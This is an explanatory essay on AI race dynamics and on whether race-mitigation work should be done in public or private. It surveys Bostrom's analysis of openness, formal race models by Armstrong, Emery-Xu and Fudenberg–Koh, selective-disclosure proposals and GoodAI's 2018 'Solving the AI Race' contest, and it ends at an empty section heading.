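# Working on the AI race in public or in private: the arguments and the record

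## The AI race and what can be said about it in public

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) first, in which each competitor has a reason to cut safety work to save time. Safety work covers technical research meant to make AI systems behave as intended, and the assessment of the risks they pose. Race mitigation is any measure meant to reduce the temptation to cut safety work, such as an agreement, a law, a shared pause or a change in incentives. People who work on race mitigation have to decide how much of their work to publish, because the developers they hope to restrain also read published papers and may learn from them how to go faster or how close their rivals are.

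### Two developers

Suppose companies A and B are each close to finishing a very capable system, and A is two months ahead. Making either system safe takes six more months once the rest of it works. If both companies do that work, A keeps its lead and neither releases anything dangerous. If only A does it, B finishes four months before A.

Suppose two AI companies can each take care or rush, and each roughly values the outcomes at 3 if both take care, 2 if it rushes alone, 1 if both rush, and 0 if it takes care alone. A company that thinks its rival will rush with probability *p* can expect 3(1 − *p*) from taking care and 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*, from rushing. Taking care is better only if *p* is below one half, so two companies that both like the careful outcome best will still rush if each thinks the other more likely than not to do so. Credible information about each other's intentions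 would give them the assurance they lack. But if rushing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and good intentions change nothing unless a penalty or a binding agreement backs them.

The heads of two frontier developers (companies that build AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day) have described their position as one of fear more than greed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would welcome a slower pace, according to The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*. Amodei said he was not slowing down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology about as fast, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Hassabis said a slowdown "would require some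 coordination". Such statements are easy to make, and a company that simply wanted to win might well say the same. In September the four biggest AI labs went further and endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

More competitors make the problem harder, because the least cautious one may determine the outcome for all the others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply much the same reasoning to the United States and China. They argue that developing AI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so whoever is willing to do it may finish first. They add that the fear of a rival turning a lead into lasting dominance can drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working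 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The people behind several of those projects dismissed safety concerns.

### Five kinds of information

Openness is not a single decision. The AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, separated technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards, and argued for a separate judgement on each. Even within the technical part she saw differences: a paper is less dangerous than code, because readers find it hard to rebuild a working program from a description. For race mitigation it helps to divide the matter into five:

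- capabilities and progress: what a developer's systems can do, how fast they are improving, and the know-how behind them, from algorithms to source code
- safety methods: techniques for making systems behave as intended, for monitoring them and for preventing misuse
- evidence of risk: results of safety tests, reports of accidents and near misses, signs that a system can deceive people or help with an attack
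- proposals for race mitigation
- a developer's own goals and plans, including who governs it and when it would slow down

*Coordinated Pausing*, a published proposal for race mitigation, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain work when a model fails. In its four versions, developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit to one auditor who tests everyone's models, or be legally required to pause. A rival would learn almost nothing from such a document about how to build a better system.

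The other boundaries are less clear. A finding that a model can break into computer networks is a warning to the public, but competitors can also learn from it what the most advanced models can do. Many safety methods are dual-use research, meaning research that serves both a protective purpose and a harmful one. They make AI safer but also speed up its development. For example, a technique that makes a system follow its developer's intentions more reliably also makes it a better product.

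### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest early treatment of how openness affects a race in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu routinely presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had recently made openness part of its name. Bostrom used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He thought this might speed up AI development somewhat, but he gave that effect little strategic weight. He was more concerned that it would leave competitors evenly matched.

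If every developer has the same algorithms, and perhaps the same code, only computing power and data still separate them, so more of them can work near the frontier. The leader then loses the option of pausing. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the system works. A team that took the six months might lose its lead to a less careful one, and a large enough pool of competitors will probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards. Safety measures that weaken a system create the same problem. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a wide lead can use it and stay ahead.

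There are still calls for the option to pause AI development. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Bostrom did not conclude that developers should keep all science and code secret. Sharing them makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Whatever a developer publishes long before the critical stage will probably have spread by then anyway, so a project might start open and become closed later. But a policy of openness that the project can reverse does not credibly commit it to sharing the benefits.

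A lead in the AI race allows the leader to be more careful but does not make that likely. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed that Washington would want to use it that way and that China would not launch a preventive war first. It is similarly uncertain whether a company that keeps its methods secret to gain time for caution would use the time that way. Sharing code would also close only part of the gap between developers if most of that gap comes from computing power.

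Bostrom was much more favourable to openness about safety techniques, which he considered "unambiguously good" provided that not much else, such as source code, was disclosed with them. He also wanted developers to share information about risks. Outsiders who can see into a system can help to make it safer but also more capable, and he gave two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system is capable and much less on whether it is safe, so groupthink and optimism can distort their judgement of safety more, and outsiders can correct it. Safety is also a public good, and disinterested outsiders are comparatively more likely to work on it than a company's own staff. Bostrom thought the opposite would hold for an exceptionally altruistic group, because less conscientious newcomers would dilute its focus, but he noted that most groups will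 regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

Much depends here on the proviso about spillover. If most safety methods also make products better, then sharing them partly shares capabilities, and Bostrom's two verdicts are in tension. How often that happens is an empirical question, and his paper offers no cases that would help answer it.

Bostrom generally welcomed openness about values, goals and governance because it builds trust. A competitor that expects to gain something from a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it. This effect could be strong. In the example of companies A and B, care becomes the better choice for any *p* below 1 if being overtaken is worth 1 instead of 0. Bostrom suggested that developers hold stock in one another, set up joint research ventures and pledge to collaborate. These measures would do more than a published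 statement of aims, which any company can write and outsiders can hardly check.

Bostrom saw both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, and it allows better forecasts of risk, so that money for safety goes where the need is greatest. It also shows a government when it would have to take control of a leading project. But Bostrom also cited a simple model he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race worse even if it helps nobody design anything. Krakovna, who discussed the paper in 2016, before its journal publication, counted forecasts and timelines among the strategic information that it is probably good to disclose. Bostrom was less sure about them in the journal version.

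### The case for working in public and the case for working in private

Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the general worry behind secrecy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People now also use the term for true information whose spread raises the expected harm. The information need not be detailed, since the bare idea of a fission bomb, or a demonstration that one is possible, may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. It need not be new either, since drawing attention to a known fact can show an adversary which of many avenues is worth exploring. But clumsy suppression often backfires. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

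Talk of a race can be hazardous in this way. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, and warn that it may feel compelled to do so if the American story of a race takes hold. This is a conjecture about how Chinese leaders would react, and there is little direct evidence for it. It is still uncomfortable for people who campaign against the race, because their warnings also spread the claim that a race is under way.

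Four arguments favour public work, and each suggests something to look for when somebody has tried it.

- Outside critics catch mistakes that insiders miss. Did criticism arrive, and did anyone change course because of it?
- Publication reaches experts whom the originators would never have thought to ask. Who came forward, and what did they add?
- Openness about aims can earn trust. Did rivals, governments or the public behave any differently afterwards?
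- Laws and agreements need supporters, who cannot back a proposal that they have not heard of. Did publicity gather a coalition strong enough to get something done?

Three favour private work.

- Published results may help the racers. Did they use them, and would they soon have had them anyway? The difference that the publication made, compared with what would have happened without it, is its counterfactual effect.
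- Public alarm may spur rivals on or draw in new ones. Did anyone speed up, or start, because of a warning?
- People negotiate more candidly when nobody will report what they say. Did privacy produce information or a concession that an open process would not have?

Secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder, and racing encourages secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues note. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company is withholding something for the sake of safety or for commercial advantage.

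### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure is a middle course between publication and silence, in which information goes to chosen recipients, such as an evaluator, a government or other companies, but not to the public. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a detailed version in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would report details of their current systems and coming training runs only to government. They would share evidence of risk and descriptions of safety measures with government, other developers and independent experts. Only developers that contributed information would receive any from other developers.

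For the scheme to work, government bodies would need the technical skill to understand the reports, the security to keep them from leaking and enough independence to act on them impartially. Kolt and colleagues accept that governments would have to build up much of this capacity. The proposal also does not settle which dual-use research should be shared with rivals. The latest techniques for aligning a model with its developer's intentions, for example, are both a capability and a means of reducing risk, so it is unclear whether to share them.

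Choosing an audience also means choosing who will have a say. Bostrom foresaw that technocrats might fear wide public engagement would produce more heated argument than insight, and that believers in direct democracy would reply that the matter is too important for programmers, chief executives and government insiders to settle among themselves.

Selective disclosure can still give the public some information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of public disclosure for outside evaluators' reviews of frontier developers, from none to detailed or continuing reports. In one arrangement, the developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redaction of sensitive passages before publication, while the evaluators keep editorial control. The paper suggests that limited disclosure may make developers more willing to take part. This is a modest form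 of the candour argument, and a plausible expectation more than a finding. An agreement could also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings. If the developer used it, the public would learn the purpose and dates of the review but not what the evaluators found.

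## Race models: is it safer when rivals know more?

Bostrom's doubts about letting competitors know each other's capabilities are based on a model he published with Armstrong and Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and calculated how much safety each would give up to win. To their surprise, the danger was lowest when no team knew how capable any team was, including itself. That result depends on strong assumptions. In later models where luck plays a part or developers can react to one another, it is often safer for rivals to know more.

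### A race that the highest score always wins

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

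A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, which seldom changes the result if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any fully careful one.

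Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. A team that is slightly less safe becomes more likely to win, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which raises its expected payoff by ε*es*/μ. The added risk lowers that payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

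If each team knows only its own capability *x*, a weak team takes fewer precautions than a strong one, because it will probably lose and the added danger of its project will rarely matter. The strongest team still wins in equilibrium, so a team of capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. If safety is proportional to capability, *s* = *kx*, a team that lowers its safety by ε can beat rivals that are stronger by up to ε/(1 − *k*). The better chance of winning balances the added risk of disaster when *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*. Safety is therefore *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1, so disasters come from races in which even the winner is weak.

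If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety *s* by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and if the leader took any more care, the runner-up would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore takes no precautions when Δ is 0. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, for example, the leader can set its safety at 0.4. The runner-up would have to drop below 0.2 to win, and it can get 0.2 by letting the leader finish.

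Averaging the winner's risk, 1 − *s*, over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the probability of disaster:

- With no knowledge of capabilities, it is 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ is below *en*, and 0 otherwise.
- With private knowledge, it is 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.
- With public knowledge, it is 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ is below *e*. Otherwise (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] comes on top of that.

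### Two examples

| What two teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster, *e* = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk of disaster, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(2*e*) | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | *x*/(*e* + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Both | Δ/*e* | 42% | 67% |

With full enmity and μ = 2, teams that know nothing choose complete safety. Teams that know only their own capability, *x*, choose a safety level of *x*/2. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 33%. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead. The average lead is also 2/3, but a lead greater than 1 adds no further safety, so the risk is 42%.

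With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, every race is more dangerous because ability matters so little, and public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge. The reversal is due to the change in enmity. Halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety a leader can maintain at any given gap, but makes a team that knows only its own capability just a third more careful. With μ = 0.5 and full enmity, the risk would be 83% under either private or public knowledge.

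As ability becomes more important, private knowledge again becomes safer than public knowledge. For two teams with *e* = 0.5, this happens once μ passes 5/3. At full enmity and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with private knowledge and 9.7% with public knowledge. This is because private knowledge is dangerous only when both teams are weak, while public knowledge is dangerous whenever they are close in ability. As μ grows, it becomes less likely that both teams are weak than that they are close.

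More teams usually mean more danger. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public knowledge from about 10% to 22%. Under private knowledge, however, the risk falls from 3% to 1.3%, since the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share knowledge of their capabilities when both μ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They doubted that anyone would have much control over whether teams did so. They also noted that secrecy can hinder trust, which could matter more than the information. For two teams with μ = 2, if openness lowered enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk under public knowledge would fall from 42% to 23%, compared with 33% for two hostile teams that keep their capabilities private. The model treats enmity as fixed, so it can't show whether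 openness about capabilities would build that much trust.

The safest condition, complete ignorance, is hardly possible any more. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers that can test working systems are no longer so ignorant. The practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends heavily on how the race works.

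### When a lead does not guarantee victory

In the Armstrong model, a team that is even slightly ahead always wins, so giving up a little safety can decide the winner. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this unrealistic because research involves luck. They kept the rest of the set-up for two states but made the outcome probabilistic. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance. A state whose *k* is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

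In the Armstrong model, two evenly matched states abandon all precautions if both know that they are level. Once luck plays a part, the payoffs imply a safety level of 2/(*me*) for each, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, they remain completely safe until *m* reaches about 2.2, because cutting corners is attractive only if it reliably brings victory. Their safety then falls to 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.11 at *m* = 20.

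When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart therefore compete less, while those that are close cut safety to get ahead. For μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated that public knowledge was safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, while weak states that don't know their rivals' capabilities keep taking risks for longer. At these settings, the advantage of secrecy disappears when decisiveness is unlimited, where Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private.

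In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published capabilities results and still invested in safety, contrary to what one would expect from the Armstrong model. This is weak evidence for their own version, since a laboratory may have other reasons to spend money on safety, such as its reputation or customer demands.

In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would accept that it had lost the race. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the rush. They cite Sputnik, launched the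 same year as Khrushchev's claim, as a case where information sped up a race instead. It showed the Americans that the race was close, and President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, pushed the delayed US satellite programme forward.

These cases illustrate the two effects but don't test them, and the missile race fits the model only in part. In the model, a state relaxes when it discovers a wide lead. The United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead, yet it kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The Soviet boasts do show that capabilities become public knowledge only if others can believe what they hear, a condition the model assumes is met.

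Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would require. Secrecy and spending grew, and the United States later carried out the first test even though Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is better early in a race or in a new field, and that private knowledge is better in the final stages or in a well-established field.

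That advice is difficult to apply to AI. Nobody has measured decisiveness, so Emery-Xu and colleagues use researchers' confidence about progress as a rough substitute. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that unfounded hype could make a race more dangerous by persuading people that cutting corners was worthwhile. If progress has since become faster and easier to predict, the same reasoning makes secrecy more likely to be the safer choice, although a developer that suddenly stops reporting its progress gives its rivals a hint about it.

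### Harm caused by the losers

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A state that is behind may carry out dangerous tests. The extended model gives the winner's safety a weight of γ, between 1/2 and 1, and the loser's safety a weight of 1 − γ. AI developers release systems throughout the race, so it seems reasonable to give the losers' safety some weight.

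Sharing the burden of safety between winner and losers generally makes states less careful. When only the winner's safety matters (γ = 1), a state that expects to win gets the full benefit of its own precautions. When the burden is shared, part of that benefit goes to its rival, just as other countries benefit when one cuts its carbon emissions. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from γ = 1 to an equal split lowers the chosen level of safety by up to 45%. Weak states become more careful if enmity is below its maximum, because their precautions now count even if they lose. But states of moderately high capability take more risks, and they are more likely to win. In simulations with public knowledge, the danger also rose steadily with the losers' share of the burden.

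Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should then pay more attention to the most capable actors, and suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader as one way to keep it from shirking. This is an argument for selectively disclosing safety methods, though the model it rests on does not include them.

A wide gap between rivals can make a race safer, but not always. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or if the rivalry is only moderate. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a dynamic model by Stafford and others, a wider gap can raise the risk when enmity is high, because a desperate laggard may gamble. Publishing proof of a large lead could then also be dangerous.

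### How cheaper safety can pay for more speed

The Armstrong and Emery-Xu models both concern knowledge of capabilities, so they do not settle whether to publish safety methods or proposals for race mitigation. A proposal for a joint pause does not reveal which team is ahead. If it works, it does so by other means, such as lowering enmity, merging teams or binding them to more safety than each would choose alone. Armstrong and colleagues favoured such measures, but their model does not cover whether public or private talks are more likely to bring them about.

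A separate line of work looks at safety methods. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) asked whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation, the group that programmed the interactive version of the model, gives a hypothetical example in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. A breakthrough makes many AI systems cheap to align with human values, and every relevant company and government learns about it, but some years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

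The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. A cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster but is usually still safer overall. Competition between companies can eliminate the benefit, because each company uses its added safety margin to get ahead of the others.

A small change to the Armstrong model shows how publishing a safety technique can leave the risk of disaster unchanged. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 that don't know their own capabilities or each other's. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and gives up 0.5 of speed for it. Then someone publishes a technique that adds 0.2 to everybody's safety without slowing anyone down. The trade-off between winning and avoiding disaster is the same as before, so both teams still want a total safety level of 0.5. With 0.2 coming from the technique, they give up only 0.3 of speed.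 Both go faster, neither gains on the other, and the risk of disaster is still 50%.

If the technique adds 0.7 instead, total safety rises to 0.7, because the teams have no precautions left to drop. Trager and colleagues' model has a similar turning point. At first, making safety cheaper may not raise total safety. It starts to help once companies reach what Modeling Cooperation call the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at that boundary, in which case any improvement makes them safer. Companies that are somewhat careful can still increase performance, so only the largest improvements are sure to help. Under some assumptions an improvement can raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation consider those assumptions restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice.

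The effect also depends on the kind of improvement. Suppose the new technique halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, instead of adding a fixed amount of safety. In the modified Armstrong model, this has the same effect as doubling μ, and the two teams go from a safety level of 0.5 to complete safety. They choose more safety because each unit slows them down less, whereas a fixed addition leaves that tradeoff unchanged. Real techniques may do some of both.

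Risk compensation is a weak argument for keeping safety methods secret, because in the ordinary case publishing them at worst leaves the risk unchanged. A stronger worry, which Modeling Cooperation acknowledges the model leaves out, is that a safety technique might help researchers push out the performance boundary itself. Modeling Cooperation also concludes that technical research may not be enough without governance. With the numbers above, if a law required both teams to keep up the effort that gave them a safety level of 0.5, the technique that added 0.2 would raise the total to 0.7.

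### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each side chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. It can learn only who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that knowledge may have a different effect where agreements are possible, because states can make their behaviour depend on what others do. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh explore that possibility in two game-theoretic models from 2026.

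Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but it also adds to the chance of a disaster that ends the profits of both. After stopping, a firm still earns money from the technology it has, but the danger continues until its rival stops too. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop provided its rival does too.

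If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a certain point at the latest. That point comes when the proportional gain in profit from another step no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

Delay can destroy this assurance. Until the news reaches its rival, a firm that has stopped loses ground while the rival keeps endangering both. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each would prefer to wait until it knows the other has stopped.

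More transparency can still backfire when trust is limited. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be of a kind that never stops. If trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, they may stop immediately or never. Faster news then means a firm loses less by waiting for proof instead of stopping first, which can remove the equilibrium in which both stop early. That equilibrium returns only when the news becomes faster still. Modest improvements in monitoring between wary rivals could therefore make matters worse, until further improvements make them better.

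Slowing down is more flexible than stopping permanently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed between a pause and full speed and change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. The danger begins when the leading firm's capability passes the level safety has reached. Firms can avoid it by "pacing", advancing together at the speed of safety.

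Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. A firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent pacing from a level start fails even when each firm can see everything the other does, because racing is too profitable. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, fear of disaster can sustain pacing however little the firms see. Between these values, the threat of a renewed race can hold both firms back, provided that a firm that starts racing cannot hide it for long.

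The gap between internal and released models matters here because it lets a firm race without being noticed. If a new model stays hidden for a time *L* before deployment, a firm that secretly goes at full speed can gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices, where *g* is the rate of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If safety advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months' work at full speed. The rival can start racing in response, but the lead will last. Beyond some maximum lag, the temptation to cheat is too strong and pacing collapses.

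Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models and assesses their risks. The evaluator would need to report how fast the firm was advancing but could leave out its methods. In the model, however, the rival is the one who responds, so a confidential report to a government would have the same effect only if the government passed on the warning or acted on it in time.

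Safety research also looks more helpful here than in the work on risk compensation. A higher *g* favours pacing, because firms can advance faster without leaving safety behind and so gain less by racing. Racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. The contrast with risk compensation arises partly because *Cooperating against Catastrophe* takes the pace of safety progress as given, so firms cannot spend less on safety work when somebody else makes it cheaper. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two players racing towards artificial general intelligence, makes the same assumption.

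In the Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Fudenberg–Koh models, rivals cannot use what they learn to build better systems, which is the most serious omission for a developer deciding what to publish. News of progress also cannot bring in a new competitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that even showing something is possible can attract more competition, but they fix the number of states at two. Openness helps in these models by revealing where a rival stands or how fast it is moving.

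## GoodAI's public contest for solutions, 2017–2018

In 2018 GoodAI, a Prague company trying to build general AI, offered $15,000 in prizes for ideas on how to keep an AI race from becoming dangerous. Anyone could enter. Marek Rosa had founded the company in 2014 with money he made from computer games, chiefly *Space Engineers*. By the summer of 2018 it had 20 researchers and was working on a general AI designed to improve itself (Rosa 2018, *Solving the AI Race finalists*).

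The contest was the second round of the General AI Challenge, for which GoodAI had set aside $5 million. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, entrants in the first round had to build software agents that could use skills they already had to learn new ones faster. The programme therefore paid for work on both capabilities and race mitigation.

### Workshops in Prague and Tokyo

Preparations began on 29 May 2017 with a workshop of six people at GoodAI's head office. Most came from GoodAI or the AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI had founded, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The participants listed the actors in a possible race and discussed diagrams of how it might unfold. One diagram, which GoodAI had drawn before the workshop, followed the choices of the first company to develop general AI. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues published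 the results that November in *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017). They considered transparency essential to solving the problem, and wanted economists, psychologists, game theorists and security experts to join a discussion that had barely spread beyond the small AI safety community.

One of their ideas was an "AI safety helpline" that would let any developer draw on shared safety research, and get help using it, without disclosing its identity or what it was building. A company that did not want its rivals to hear about a safety problem could still get it fixed. The helpline would also spread safety methods without revealing how far any developer had got, which is an advantage if knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous.

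But because the companies would be anonymous, the advisers could not tell a careful company from a reckless one, or check whether a technique had made a product safer or merely better. Companies would also not learn that a rival had asked for help, so a company that suspected its rival of cutting corners would have just as much reason to cut them itself. Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that some forms of cooperation that seem intuitive might make AI less safe, but they did not apply the warning to the helpline.

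Fourteen people attended a second workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, including Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, academics from Cambridge, Tokyo and Peking University, researchers from two Japanese companies and a journalist from Scientific American. The round's working title was "AI Race Avoidance", but at the workshop the organisers came to think that a race should be guided or managed, since competition can also be useful. They later renamed the round "Solving the AI Race".

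Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership gave three reasons in their report on the Tokyo workshop for looking for solutions in public:

- **Trust:** if nothing is hidden, everyone can learn about the topic, and this leads to more trust.
- **Inclusion:** the matter is relevant to every person alive, so people from all disciplines should take part.
- **The futility of silence:** if a race is under way, not discussing it will achieve nothing.

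The last of these compares public discussion with no discussion and leaves out selective disclosure. The report's appendix came closer to addressing that option, listing among its unanswered questions "how open shall we be in publishing 'solutions' to the AI race?"

### The rules and the winners

The contest ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. Entrants could send policy proposals, analyses of the race, roadmaps or suggestions for a better approach to the whole problem. Each entry needed a summary of at most two pages, with no limit on additional material. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, 194 people from 41 countries registered, and the company received 59 submissions. Its staff read them all and passed an anonymised shortlist to five judges. GoodAI named the judges as Rosa; the computer scientists Virginia Dignum and Roman Yampolskiy; the technology policy researcher Danit Gal,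 who had been at the Tokyo workshop; and Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at the investment firm Zeroth.ai.

The judges gave each entry from 0 to 3 points on five criteria:

- impact: how far it could improve the chances of a positive future for humanity
- feasibility: how practical it would be to carry out
- acceptance: how likely the actors involved would be to agree to it, for example by pledging to it in public
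- integrity: how ethical it was, ideally without putting any actor at a disadvantage
- novelty: whether anyone had suggested it before

The contest had no separate criterion for whether publishing an entry could do harm, a question from the Tokyo appendix, but a judge might have considered it under impact. All entrants gave GoodAI permission to publish their work. The company could presumably have held back an entry that worried it, although the original plan from Prague was to publish the proposals under an open licence with their authors' names.

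GoodAI announced the results on 18 July. *Solving the AI Race Finalists* (Worley, 2018) lists the six winners. Prizes of $3,000 each went to Kesavan Athimoolam's paper on mitigating the problems of a race, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's classification of safety solutions, and Ehrik Aldana's theory of international coordination. Runner-up prizes of $2,000 each went to David Klimek's framework for managing risks, Gordon Worley's plan for self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho's proposal for a guild of AI engineers.

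### Could the winning entries have helped a racer?

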